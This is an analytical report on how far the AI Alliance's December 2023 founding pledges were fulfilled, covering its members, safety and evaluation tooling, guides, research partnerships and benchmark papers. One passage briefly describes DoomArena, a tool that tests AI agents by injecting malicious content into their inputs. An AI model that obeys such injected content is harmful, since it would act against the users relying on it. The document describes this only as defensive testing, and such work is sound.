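# The AI Alliance's founding pledges of December 2023 and what its members delivered

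## What the founding statement promised and how delivery can be judged

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, public agencies and non-profits that supports open research and open technology in artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023. Its founding statement, published that day, lists six objectives and 57 founding members, including IBM and Meta. Three years on, it is hard to judge which objectives the members met, because the founders promised very little that an outsider could measure.

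The Alliance launched during an argument about how AI companies should release their models. OpenAI and Google let customers use their strongest models only through their own services. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model (the numerical parameters that training produces), so developers could download the model and run it themselves. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) described an open and a closed camp that disagreed about safety and about who would profit. Governments were weighing the same question. President Biden's recent executive order had called for further study of models with public weights, and European Union negotiators were about to decide whether to exempt some free and open-source AI components from new rules. These pending decisions are important context for the Alliance's objective on policymakers.

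### Who joined and who stayed out

Companies made up fewer than half of the founding members.

| Type | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Companies (25) | Aitomatic, AMD, Anyscale, Cerebras, Dell Technologies, Fenrir, FPT Software, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, LangChain, LlamaIndex, Meta, OpenTeams, Oracle, Quansight, Red Hat, Roadzen, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, ServiceNow, Silo AI, Sony Group, Stability AI, Together AI |
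| Universities and university institutes (19) | Cornell, Dartmouth, EPFL (Lausanne), ETH Zurich, Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Imperial College London, Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, INSAIT (Sofia), Keio, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, New York University, Notre Dame, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, TU Munich, UC Berkeley's computing college, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, University of Texas at Austin, University of Tokyo, Yale |
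| Public agencies and laboratories (5) | A*STAR (Singapore), CERN, the International Centre for Theoretical Physics, NASA, the US National Science Foundation |
| Non-profit and other research bodies (8) | Cleveland Clinic, Fast.ai, Linux Foundation, Mass Open Cloud Alliance, MLCommons, NumFOCUS, Partnership on AI, Simons Foundation |

The count of 57 slightly overstates the number of independent participants. Red Hat is an IBM subsidiary, and Travis Oliphant was chief executive of both OpenTeams and Quansight.

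OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Nvidia stayed out of the Alliance. Four of them (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic) already had their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Some of the absent companies were still indirectly linked to the Alliance. IT World Canada's *New AI Alliance to advance open source AI convenes IBM, Meta, AMD* pointed out that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind and Microsoft had created the Partnership on AI, a founding member. Some developers of open models were also absent. *Champion for Openness*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the members did not include the makers of GPT Neo and Mistral, models with more permissive licences than Llama 2.

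Analysts at New Street Research saw the Alliance as a coalition against the market leaders, according to a note carried in Fierce Network's *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance poised to square up*. They thought its members wanted common standards to keep any leader from building too closed a system around its own products. This commercial explanation fits the hardware members well enough, since AMD, Intel and Cerebras all sell chips that compete with Nvidia's, but it explains less about why NASA or the universities joined.

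### The six objectives

The founders set out their objectives in this order:

1. Develop and deploy benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems), along with evaluation standards and tools. This includes the most concrete item in the statement, a catalog of vetted safety, security and trust tools, which the founders also undertook to promote among developers.
2. Advance the "ecosystem" of open foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular jobs. The founders had in mind models that work in many languages, models that combine text with images or other media, and models for science. They did not undertake to train any particular one.
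3. Foster a wider choice of AI accelerators, the chips that run AI workloads, by getting more people to write and adopt the software those chips need. No one promised new hardware.
4. Support AI skills and exploratory research around the world, and help students and academics to contribute to important model and tool projects.
5. Produce educational material for the public and policymakers on the benefits and risks of AI and on "precision regulation", IBM's term for rules aimed at particular uses of AI and not at the technology as such.
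6. Start initiatives to promote safe and beneficial AI development in the open, and hold events where members explore uses of AI and show what they do with open technology.

The founders used firmer language for their promises about organisation. They wrote that the Alliance "will begin its work" by forming member-driven working groups across all these areas, and that it "will also establish" a governing board and a technical oversight committee to advance the work and set project standards. Anyone can check whether a board exists, and Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023) reported that neither the board nor the committee existed on launch day. *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) reported that Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research division, said the founders were still working out governance and might create a separate non-profit.

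The first working groups started before the boards of directors were in place. At the launch, Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, said in an interview for TechTarget's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance to promote open AI* that a safety and trust group had already begun to meet. In February 2024 the AI Alliance formally announced its first two groups, one on safety and trust tooling and one on policy advocacy. Work on models, hardware and skills came later. The boards followed only in June 2025, when the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profit bodies.

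### What the wording commits anyone to

The founders wrote that the Alliance "plans to start or enhance projects" that meet all six objectives. A plan is weaker than a commitment, but the word "enhance" matters more because it lets work that members already had under way count towards the pledge. The founders set no deadline, budget or quantity for any objective. They wrote that members would "pool resources and knowledge", but did not specify how much of either, or whose.

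Some of the press coverage made the promises sound firmer than they were. Axios reported that members had "committed to work on" open foundation models, and Weiss listed putting capital into AI research funds among the group's objectives, though the founding statement mentions no such fund. Gil told Weiss that IBM had committed about $100 million to universities for AI research over five years, but IBM made that commitment on its own. In an interview for *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023), Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice president for AI research, spoke of "double-digit billion dollars" of research capacity across the membership. That figure covers what the members spend on research anyway, and none of it was pledged to the Alliance.

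A few members offered something specific. Red Hat said it would let other members use its OpenShift software platforms, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Meta and others team up with academia and advocacy groups* (2023). The Linux Foundation offered a "neutral home" for essential pieces of AI technology. The director of the National Science Foundation said researchers would get the Alliance's tools through a national programme of shared AI resources, then about to start as a pilot. These offers were voluntary, and most other members quoted in the statement expressed only support or hope.

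The Alliance's later guidance to members is no stricter. Its help page *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance* refers to a "general consensus" that a member should take an active part in at least one focus area or project "and/or" support the community. The Community, the charitable one of the two bodies formed in 2025, charges no fee. It expects members to bring resources, but the Alliance does not specify an amount. The pledges therefore bind the coalition loosely and any single member hardly at all, so if an objective failed, it would be difficult to name the organisation that broke its word.

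### How the launch was received

The founding statement did not require members to release models, or anything else, openly. The founders also did not define "open". When Lazzaro asked for a definition, Raghavan declined to give one and said that a working group would look at degrees of openness. Lazzaro was wary of this because of Meta's leading role in the group. Researchers had earlier that year described Meta's claim that Llama 2 was open source as "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", and a coalition that graded openness might move the standard towards Meta's practice.

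Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in the statement that sharing tools and knowledge would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". He also told Axios that Meta's priority was more open collaboration in research, whether or not it led to more open models. His point is fair for most of the objectives, since a company with closed models can use a good benchmark or a training course as well as anyone. It does not apply to the objective on foundation models, where the founders promised openness itself.

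David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, a critic of open models, told O'Brien that people could use even current models for election disinformation, and that scientists should think twice about how widely they share such technology. Axios reported that the Alliance's safeguard at launch was guidance on model deployment from the Partnership on AI. Critics replied that usage policies do little to stop a malicious user who already has the model. This gives the promised safety tools some importance, because the founders were arguing that openness and safety go together.

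Industry analysts mostly doubted that the alliance would produce results. Andy Thurai of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE that the launch looked like "more of an attention-seeking headline than anything concrete", and that other people's tools already covered much of the planned work. Fierce Network reported that Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights and Strategy thought success would depend on how fast the members agreed and on real research resources, and that he wanted some early successes. Mark Beccue of the Futurum Group was more hopeful, telling TechTarget that working groups mean that "you will get something done".

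### A scale for delivery

Pledges this loose can hardly be broken, so asking whether the Alliance kept its word in a strict sense leads nowhere much. It is more useful to ask how far each one got. The delivery scale has four steps:

- Work started: a named group or project exists, with people on it and a stated task.
- Output released: anyone can obtain the result, be it software, a dataset, a model or a guide.
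- Output maintained: someone keeps correcting and updating it after the release.
- Output used by outsiders: people who do not belong to member organisations rely on it.

The scale measures progress, not quality, and a widely used tool can still be poor. It also fits some objectives better than others. For an event, "maintained" can only mean that the organisers held it again, and "used by outsiders" that non-members attended.

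The evidence gets weaker towards the end of the scale. Most of it comes from the Alliance itself, which matters little for a release that anyone can download and check, but matters more for outside use. The AI Alliance's *Our first year*, published in December 2024, reports 93 "active core and affiliated projects" and more than 1,200 working group collaborators. Neither figure is enough to place any pledge on the scale, because an active project may have released nothing yet and a collaborator may be someone who joined one call.

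The total of 93 also does not show whether the output would exist without the Alliance. Thurai, a critic, cited MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for AI performance, as work that others were already doing and therefore as evidence that the Alliance was redundant. The founders had listed MLPerf among their members' creations as evidence of the Alliance's strength. Its maker, MLCommons, is a founding member, but MLPerf existed before the Alliance, so the Alliance can take no credit for creating it.

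The Alliance's project categories help a little in judging delivery, because they show who owns a project, though not how mature it is. As of March 2026, its GitHub page distinguishes core projects, which the Alliance owns and manages, from supported projects, which a member organisation owns and manages with collaborators from elsewhere. (In 2025 the Alliance called core projects "managed".) Both kinds must meet minimum requirements on transparency, licensing and openness to new contributors, but the owner of a supported project does not have to hand over its intellectual property. The LF AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body, was stricter about ownership. *A guide to hosting your project in LF AI* (2019) required neutral ownership of assets such as trademarks, and it also sorted projects by stage of development.

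The Alliance also uses a looser label, "affiliated projects", for members' own work. AI Alliance's *Our members are building the future of AI* includes BigCode, the collaboration behind the StarCoder model, which the founders had already listed as an achievement in December 2023. *Our first year* counts core and affiliated projects together, so its total of 93 cannot show how much the Alliance itself started.

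As a rough rule, a core project probably exists because of the Alliance, while a supported project would probably have existed anyway. But one company's staff might write nearly all of a core project, and a supported project might have stalled without help from other members, so it is worth checking when the work began and who did it. The AI Alliance's project list of July 2025 gives the principal developer of many entries. It lists IBM Research for unitxt, a library for evaluating AI systems, and ServiceNow for GEO-Bench, a benchmark for models that analyse satellite data. For SemiKong, a language model for the semiconductor industry, it lists Aitomatic, Tokyo Electron, FPT Software and the Alliance itself as developers. If a member had a project before it joined, the Alliance can claim credit only for later improvements, which are usually hard to isolate.

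### The catalog as an example

Work on the promised catalog of vetted safety, security and trust tools, for example, would have started once a group took on the task and began to agree on what "vetted" meant. It might mean that a tool had passed a test or that an independent expert had reviewed it.

The catalog would count as released once it was public and showed which tools had passed vetting and why. A page of links without those reasons would fulfil only part of the pledge. Maintaining the catalog would mean publishing dated revisions, removing abandoned tools and checking new versions again. This matters more for safety tools than for most software, because attackers adapt and last year's filter may no longer work. To establish outside use, a reviewer would need to find developers at non-member organisations who chose a tool because of the catalog, since page views and tool downloads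 would not show this.

The Alliance would deserve credit for selecting and testing tools, but not for tools that IBM, Meta or anyone else had already published. At the launch, it had only members' existing work to show. Axios reported that an Alliance spokesperson pointed reporters to open-source toolkits for explainability, privacy, robustness and fairness, and the founding statement lists the same kinds of toolkits among the things members had already made. By February 2024 the Alliance was describing the safety group's task as "a showcase of tools, blogs, newsletters, and whitepapers", and no longer used the word "vetted".

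## Published tools and guides: safety, evaluation, skills, hardware and policy

The Alliance has published several guides and a lot of documentation since its launch, but no catalog of vetted safety tools. It was still promising one in May 2024, when the AI Alliance's *Focus areas* listed "establishing a catalog of vetted tools for safety, security, and trust" among its current work, although three months earlier it had described the safety group's task without the word "vetted".

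The AI Alliance followed up with a web page of suggestions, *Evaluators and Benchmarks*. As of September 2025, the page referred readers to the catalog included with IBM's unitxt library and listed "possible candidates" for a catalog of the Alliance's own. Do-Not-Answer, a dataset from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence of prompts that a responsible model should refuse, clearly belongs on the list. It is harder to see why a developer looking for safety tools would want Kepler, which measures the resources that computing uses, or 638,180 human judgements of how alike faces look, which Sony AI and the University of Tokyo released for noncommercial use only. One entry, on social stigma, had a "TODO" in place of a description. No entry came with a record of a test or review by the Alliance.

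Members compiled a longer list in a post on the state of open-source AI safety at the end of 2024. In it, Spisak, Greco and colleagues described ten "guardrail" tools, most of which filter a model's inputs or outputs, and a dozen tools for measuring safety. They presented the list as a brief survey of what they had seen in the community and did not say they had tested any of the tools. Several came from their own employers, including Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian.

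By March 2026 the AI Alliance was "identifying and endorsing" evaluation tools, according to its *Evaluation Reference Stack*. The stated criteria were that a tool already be widely used and have the potential to become an industry standard, so endorsement does not show that a tool has been vetted. Popularity is a poor test of a safety tool, since attackers have the most reason to study the filters that everyone uses. The Alliance's project list of 19 November 2026 includes a catalog of datasets scored by trust, but no equivalent for safety tools. The vetted catalog of safety tools is still at "work started" on the delivery scale.

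### The Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative

The page of candidates was part of a larger plan. The safety working group published version 0.1.0 of the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluations* (2024) on 12 October 2024, and the coalition formally launched the project at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. An evaluation measures how a model or an application responds to inputs, for instance whether it produces hate speech or invents facts. Many organisations had already written evaluations, but the working group thought that application developers with little experience could not easily find the right ones or run them.

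The AI Alliance's *Announcing the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative (TSEI)* describes a design with four parts: a taxonomy, evaluators, leaderboards and a reference stack. The taxonomy sorts the things a developer might want to test. Good taxonomies of risks and harms existed, so the group wanted to extend the idea to matters such as usefulness and performance. Each entry would have evaluators, the code and data that carry out a test, and a set of these could form a benchmark. On the leaderboards, users would filter the evaluations by field or purpose and see how popular open models scored. They would then download a configuration of the chosen evaluators and run it privately on the reference stack, a standard bundle of software.

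The AI Alliance's *Evaluation Platform Reference Stack* combines tools that others had built. It uses lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, to run the tests and collect the results, and unitxt to define the individual tests. With unitxt, an author describes what a test consists of instead of writing a program, so a user can run it without executing a stranger's code. This is useful for a catalog that anyone can contribute to. Another tool, possibly Arize Phoenix, would record what happened during a run. The Alliance acknowledged that some evaluators would not use unitxt and that some would not run on the harness at all, so the stack could not cover the whole catalog.

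Much less of this exists as working code than the design suggests.

| Part | What the Alliance had published | Date of evidence | Delivery scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Documentation on the project's website | January 2026 | Output released |
| Evaluators | A link to IBM's unitxt catalog and a list of candidates | September 2025 | Work started |
| Leaderboards | One working application, SafetyBAT; the configurable leaderboards were "a work in progress" | End of 2024; September 2025 | Output released in part |
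| Reference stack | A design, and commands for installing lm-evaluation-harness; the unitxt example was missing | September 2025 | Work started |

SafetyBAT is the clearest example of a working tool. It is a safety version of BenchBench, a software package that checks how far different benchmarks agree with one another, and the Alliance hosts it on its own space. It helps anyone choosing between benchmarks, but it is not the promised service, which would let a developer pick tests and run them elsewhere.

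The project's code repository grew slowly. According to a mirrored copy of the AI Alliance's *The-AI-Alliance/trust-safety-evals* from March 2025, it held only "skeleton" documentation, with code to follow soon. A mirrored copy from December 2025 includes instructions for synchronising the BenchBench code. The Alliance had rewritten the reference stack's website by March 2026, but the site still described the components as "possible". In November 2026 the Alliance listed the stack as a current project, along with Evaluation Is for Everyone, which is meant to help developers find and deploy the tests themselves.

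In December 2025, the repository had only 12 stars (users' bookmarks) and two forks (users' own copies) on GitHub, the site where the Alliance keeps its code, according to Good First Issue's statistics page *The-AI-Alliance/trust-safety-evals*. These low counts do not prove that the work is useless, because a developer who followed the Alliance's advice would install the harness from EleutherAI and unitxt from IBM, leaving no trace in the Alliance's repository. The 38 open issues could be complaints from users or the project team's own to-do list. Use by outsiders remains unproven for every part of the initiative.

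### The turn to application testing

While work on the catalog stalled, the safety group became more interested in how to test applications built on generative AI. Dean Wampler of IBM, who became co-leader of the safety work when the Alliance started, explained the change in September 2025 in *How Can We Test Enterprise AI Applications?* He wrote that he and most other developers of business software did not know how to test these applications. Programmers can write pass-or-fail tests for conventional software because it should give the same output for the same input, but a generative model may answer the same question differently each time.

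The group proposed adapting the methods that AI researchers use to evaluate models. Instead of a test with one correct output, a developer would write a small benchmark for one behaviour of the application and judge the results statistically. By June 2026, the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects* described this as the current focus and used the terms "unit benchmarks", "integration benchmarks" and "acceptance benchmarks", named after the usual stages of software testing.

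This project is further along than the catalog. The AI Alliance's *README for Testing Generative AI Agent Applications*, in a mirrored copy from May 2026, describes a published guide with example code. Good First Issue's *The-AI-Alliance/ai-application-testing* shows that contributors were still changing the repository on 12 December 2025, when it had six stars. The project has therefore reached "output maintained", at least up to that date. It is debatable whether it fulfils the founders' pledge to provide tools for responsible development. Testing is part of responsible development, but an application can pass every test of its intended functions and still be unsafe.

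The most complete safety software on the Alliance's lists belongs to its members. The AI Alliance's *AI Safety, Governance, and Education* of March 2026 marks neither unitxt nor DoomArena as a core project. DoomArena simulates attacks on AI agents. It wraps the environment an agent is tested in, adds malicious content to the agent's input, and checks whether the attack worked.

### The safety guide and the survey

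The safety group's most finished product is the AI Alliance's *AI Trust and Safety User Guide*, which introduces the subject to developers and managers who are new to it. Most of the guide explains other organisations' approaches: the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Meta's safety research, Mozilla's guidance on trustworthy AI, the AILuminate benchmarks from MLCommons, and a project run jointly by academics and the armed forces. A chapter on cybersecurity and some recommendations for building safe systems follow.

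The trust and safety user guide is a core project under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text. Contributors last changed it on 1 December 2025, according to Good First Issue's *The-AI-Alliance/trust-safety-user-guide*, which lists 14 stars. By April 2026, SrcLog's *trust-safety-user-guide* listed 15. The guide has reached "output maintained", though in April 2026 the Alliance was still asking for help to "greatly expand" the advice on how to apply it. People can read the guide on its website without visiting the repository, so the star count is a poor measure of its readership.

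In the survey from the end of 2024, Spisak and colleagues asked members what they did about safety and what they lacked. They received 110 responses, which they round down to "100 AI Alliance members" in their summary. Respondents rated the importance of safety at about 8 out of 10 on average, and cited legal pressure as the main reason, ahead of regulation and customer satisfaction. Two thirds had not come across a use of AI that was too risky to deploy. Chatbots, coding assistants and summarisation were the most common applications, and OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama were the most popular models. When asked what was missing, respondents put better safety evaluations first, because they did not trust the existing benchmarks. Automated red-teaming (software that attacks a model to find its weaknesses) and better guardrails came next.

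The figures apply to the people who answered and not much beyond them. About half of the respondents, some 55 people, worked for enterprises, but only 19% of the Alliance's roughly 140 members, about 27 organisations, were enterprises. Either several people from the same company replied or the survey defined "enterprise" more broadly, so the 110 responses do not represent 110 members. Start-ups made up 35% of the membership but a far smaller share of the replies. Spisak and colleagues gave no response rate. Llama's popularity among respondents is not very surprising, since Meta and IBM led the safety group.

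The finding about benchmarks still has some value because the members were criticising a field in which many of them work. It also supports the reasoning behind the evaluation initiative. As of March 2026, the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety* listed no later edition of the survey, so the survey's status is "output released".

### The competencies guide

The main product of the skills pledge is the AI Alliance's *Guide to Essential Competencies for AI*, which the skills working group wrote with the Aspen Institute, a US non-profit. The group reviewed existing skills frameworks and curricula, spoke to people in the field, and tested a draft at a workshop that Meta hosted in September 2024.

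The guide divides competence in AI into five areas: responsible use, identifying data limitations, data analysis, machine learning, and "AI logic", which covers older systems built on explicit rules. Each area has four levels. Fluency means being able to do basic tasks with AI tools and follow a conversation about them. Proficiency means using the tools critically and without much help, Expertise means being able to adapt the technology, and Mastery means leading others or building something new. The guide pairs each piece of knowledge with a way to demonstrate it. For example, someone who knows that AI systems "hallucinate" should be able to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones.

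Seven role profiles set targets for different kinds of people, from "novice users", such as school students and shop workers, to senior AI developers. Policymakers and business leaders should reach Expertise in responsible use and data limitations, and Proficiency in the rest. The guide estimates that they could do this in weeks or months. That looks optimistic for a legislator with no technical background, who would have to become proficient in machine learning. The profiles also recommend free or cheap courses, many of them from Alliance members such as IBM and Intel.

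The guide is intended mostly for people who train others, including teachers, employers, community organisations and course designers. There is little evidence that they use it. The guide's chapter on use is nearly all about the future. Meta "may use" it for training, New York University faculty "will explore" it for a revised undergraduate curriculum, and the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation would look at building it into an online tool for employers. Only IBM reported past use, saying that the framework had helped shape its SkillsBuild courses, but IBM co-chaired the group that wrote the guide, so this is not outside use. In *AI Education, Digital Credentials, and Verified Skills*, Glover of the Aspen Institute promoted the guide to employers and looked forward to hearing how readers were using it.

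The guide was presented as "one draft of many to come". The Alliance's November 2026 project list does not include it, but does include a newer core project, a catalog of public resources on AI in teaching and research. The competencies guide has reached the "output released" stage and shows little sign of maintenance.

### The research resource partnership

The National Science Foundation's director had said researchers would get the Alliance's tools through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that shares computing power, data and models. The NAIRR pilot began on 24 January 2024, and the AI Alliance announced its contribution on 17 September 2025.

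Three Alliance members supplied resources for projects by researchers and educators. The Mass Open Cloud, a computing service for researchers, provided processors and storage. Red Hat provided its platform for developing and running AI applications. IBM Research provided its Granite models, along with tools for adapting models and converting documents. Researchers and educators could apply to a core AI track or a science track until 1 October 2025, and successful applicants would get usage credit to match their project's needs. The Alliance did not publish the total value of the credit.

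In December 2025, Red Hat Research's *Red Hat-IBM Research announce the selection of NAIRR Deep Partnership projects* (2025) named eight university projects. They include work on merging specialised coding models, compressing the memory that AI agents need for long tasks, and keeping an agent's mistakes from corrupting the system it works on. The teams got computing time, technical support and, where needed, data on power consumption. All eight are research projects, and none has a title about teaching or about the materials, medicine and Earth observation models offered in the science track. Students may well have worked on them, but the organisers reported no separate provision for students.

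The AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program* lists eight projects that received help. Three are at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and two at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, both founding members. One is at Boston University, which helps to run the Mass Open Cloud. The other two are at the University of Chicago and the University of Georgia, which were not founding members. If neither has joined since, their projects are the best evidence in the record of tools and services that outsiders used something the Alliance arranged.

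The projects were due to finish by 30 June 2026. In August 2026 Red Hat Research's *NSF NAIRR Deep Partnership Program Projects* still described them in the future tense and listed nothing under "Publications". Academic papers often take longer than that to appear, and the teams may have published elsewhere. The partnership provided access to members' existing products for about seven months. The Alliance brought the three suppliers together, a modest version of what the director had promised.

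### Hardware

The hardware group produced a guide but, judging by its published work, no software. The AI Alliance's *AI Accelerator Software Ecosystem Guide* (2024) reached version 1.0.0 on 23 September 2024. One writer from IBM and two from the UXL Foundation, an industry body for open accelerator software, wrote the guide and thanked AMD, Intel, Meta and Modular in it.

*Unlocking AI Potential*, by Edelsohn, Richards and Wong, covers the software between an AI model and the chip. A developer usually writes a model in a framework such as PyTorch, and other programs must turn each operation into instructions for a particular accelerator. The paper describes the available paths as "very fragmented and parochial" and explains the main ones. Some tools translate code written for Nvidia's CUDA system into AMD's equivalent. Triton, a language from OpenAI, can produce code for both companies'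 chips, and Google's XLA compiler serves several frameworks and many types of hardware. The paper is helpful to developers who want to move away from Nvidia, but it only indirectly advances the founders' pledge to boost contributions to such software and its adoption.

The AI Alliance also said that its *Hardware Enablement Working Group* would contribute benchmarks and metrics for running models, for fine-tuning them and for the energy that large workloads consume. None appears among the AI Alliance's projects in 2026. In January 2026, more than a year after version 1.0.0, the guide's PDF was still labelled a draft and the group was still inviting people to join. The projects page of August 2026 had four categories, none of them for hardware. In November the guide was back on the list, filed under the Open Agent Hub, a collection of projects on AI agents. It is marked "output released" and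 shows no clear sign of maintenance.

### Policy and public education

The Alliance's policy work has mostly been advocacy. On 24 September 2024 it published a statement supporting a veto of SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The Alliance said it supported thoughtful regulation but that the bill did not strike the right balance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. Many companies and politicians had also asked for a veto, so the Alliance's influence on his decision is impossible to estimate.

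In another statement, the AI Alliance urged the US Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would make the research resource permanent. It also argued against unnecessary restrictions on model weights, citing findings from the Department of Commerce. Both positions follow from the coalition's case for openness and would suit members that release open models or supply researchers.

Statements like these are published output, but they are advocacy rather than the educational material on AI and its regulation that the founders had promised. The competencies guide, with its profile for policymakers, and the safety guide come closer. Neither is mainly about regulation, however, and the project list of November 2026 has no explainer on the subject. In August 2026 the Alliance still had a separate category for education and advocacy, with regional programmes for the United States, Europe and the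 Asia-Pacific. By 19 November it had moved advocacy into its safety and governance category, and the regional programmes were no longer listed.

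## Research results: benchmarks and open models

The founders' first two objectives, benchmarks and open foundation models, have led to papers with experimental results. This work is further along than the evaluation stack, but most of it came from a few members' own laboratories, and there is little sign that anyone outside the coalition relies on it.

### Benchmarks for satellite and aerial images

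*GEOBench-VLM* (2024) introduced a test for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. General tests of these models leave out much of what satellite image analysts need, such as counting large numbers of objects, finding very small ones and spotting changes between two dates. The benchmark has 31 tasks in eight categories and more than 10,000 manually checked questions. Of the 2024 models tested, LLaVA-OneVision did best, picking the right answer 41.7% of the time, slightly more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o and about twice as often as guessing would. Researchers at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built the benchmark with colleagues from IBM and ServiceNow, all founding members, and the Alliance hosts it on GitHub.

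*GEO-Bench-2* (2025) tests geospatial foundation models, which developers adapt to jobs like mapping crops or floods. ServiceNow's original GEO-Bench, which predates the Alliance, had no tasks for detecting objects or outlining each one separately. The new version adds both kinds of task and covers 19 datasets with permissive licences, grouped by "capability" so that users can see which models do well on, for example, high-resolution images.

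No model did best on every task, which suggests that no single geospatial model can yet serve every purpose. Models trained on ordinary photographs did best on high-resolution images, while models trained on satellite data did better on tasks that used many spectral bands, such as those in agriculture and disaster response.

The field needed a common test. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found 47 cases where papers reported scores at least five points apart for what looked like the same model on the same benchmark. In 18 of those cases, the gap was at least ten points. Nearly all the audited papers predate GEO-Bench-2, so the audit can't show whether that benchmark helped.

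*Earth Embeddings* (August 2026) argues that the field still needs a shared, independently maintained leaderboard "rather than more one-off benchmarks", and gives a newer toolkit, TorchGeo-Bench, as an example of a solution. Some researchers may well use GEO-Bench-2, but it had not become the common standard. One reason may be a lack of independence, since IBM helped to build both the benchmark and some of the models it ranks, including Prithvi and TerraMind.

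### CUBE, a common wrapper for agent benchmarks

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, so testing one requires a working environment, not just a list of questions. WebArena, a test of web browsing, runs a small private internet with its own shops and forums. OSWorld gives the agent a complete desktop computer and needs at least 20 gigabytes of memory for each agent. A researcher who wants to try one agent on five such benchmarks often has to write five separate connectors, then write them again when moving to another evaluation platform.

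*CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that would remove most of the "integration tax", its term for the work of adapting a benchmark to each platform. A benchmark's author would adapt it to the standard once, and any platform that supports the standard could then run it. The agent finds and uses the available actions through the Model Context Protocol, an existing standard for connecting AI models to tools. The platform resets tasks and collects scores with commands modelled on Gym, a long-established interface for training agents by trial and error. The author states what computing resources the benchmark needs, and whoever runs it decides where to get them.

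The proposal sensibly requires every wrapped benchmark to come with a few debug tasks and a scripted agent that solves them, so anyone can confirm that the scoring works without paying to run a language model. Benchmarks that also pass a stress test would earn a badge in a public registry. These checks are closer to vetting than anything the Alliance has done for its promised catalog of safety tools, although a badge would show only that a benchmark runs properly, not that it measures something useful.

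CUBE has no experimental result to report, because the paper is a proposal. It compares the standard with its rivals as of March 2026:

| System | Coverage in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| CUBE | 9 wrapped benchmarks |
| AgentBeats | More than 250 benchmarks |
| Harbor | More than 46 adapters for existing benchmarks |
| NeMo Gym | More than 40 environments |
| OpenEnv | More than 30 environments |

The platforms' totals count slightly different things, but CUBE was plainly far behind. In April *CUBE*, the AI Alliance's post announcing the project, put its total at ten of the more than 300 agent benchmarks that Lacoste and colleagues believe exist. They say the platforms do different jobs and could all use CUBE underneath. They add that OpenEnv leaves users to set up any shared servers themselves, and that Harbor's catalogue lacks WebArena and OSWorld because Harbor does not manage such servers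 either.

Lacoste and colleagues discuss whether researchers need fewer benchmarks rather than easier access to hundreds of them. They reject this option because, they argue, developers would tune their agents to any small fixed set. That worry is reasonable, but a standard is of little use until others adopt it, and the Alliance's own members are divided. Meta and Hugging Face are behind OpenEnv, while a group at the University of California, Berkeley, is behind AgentBeats. Both companies and the university were founding members.

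Anyone can install the software. ServiceNow AI Research's *Common Unified Benchmark Environments* names that laboratory as the principal developer. The paper's other authors include researchers from IBM and Berkeley, and from two universities that were not founding members, Carnegie Mellon and Ohio State. Their co-authorship shows some outside interest, but not that the software is in use. In April the Alliance was still working on integration with the major platforms, and Lacoste and colleagues were aiming for a "critical mass" of benchmarks by the end of 2026.

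### SemiKong and other specialist models

SemiKong, the semiconductor model, is the best-documented model for which the Alliance can claim partial credit. It focuses on etching, which removes material from a silicon wafer to form the parts of a chip. *SemiKong* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers made the model from Meta's Llama 3, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

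SemiKong's developers first continued training Llama 3 on technical books, patents and about 20,000 research papers, 708 of them on etching. They then trained it on 50,000 questions with answers, all written by OpenAI's models, so part of SemiKong's training data came from closed competitors. The whole dataset came to 525.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is small for this kind of work.

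To compare models, the team had a language model score each answer on six criteria drawn from engineers' comments. Each total below is the sum of the six scores.

| Model | Test against Llama 3 | Test against commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| SemiKong 70B | 24.02 | 22.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.35 | not included |
| SemiKong 8B | 20.81 | not included |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.49 | not included |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not included | 22.16 |
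| Claude 3 Opus | not included | 21.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not included | 21.25 |
| Command-R | not included | 21.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | not included | 17.90 |

The specialist training raised the larger model's score by about 7% and the smaller one's by less than 2%. Model size mattered more, since the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily beat the specialist 8-billion-parameter SemiKong.

A more serious problem is that the six marking criteria do not include correctness. They are clarity, practicality, brevity, logical flow, suitability for an expert reader and use of examples. An engineer would care about correctness first, and a model can learn to write like an expert much faster than it can learn to be right. Oddly, Claude 3 Haiku scored highest of the three Anthropic models in the test despite being the smallest, which suggests that the marking favoured short answers. The commercial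 comparison leaves out GPT-4o, which had written most of the training answers. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain why SemiKong's total differs between the two tests.

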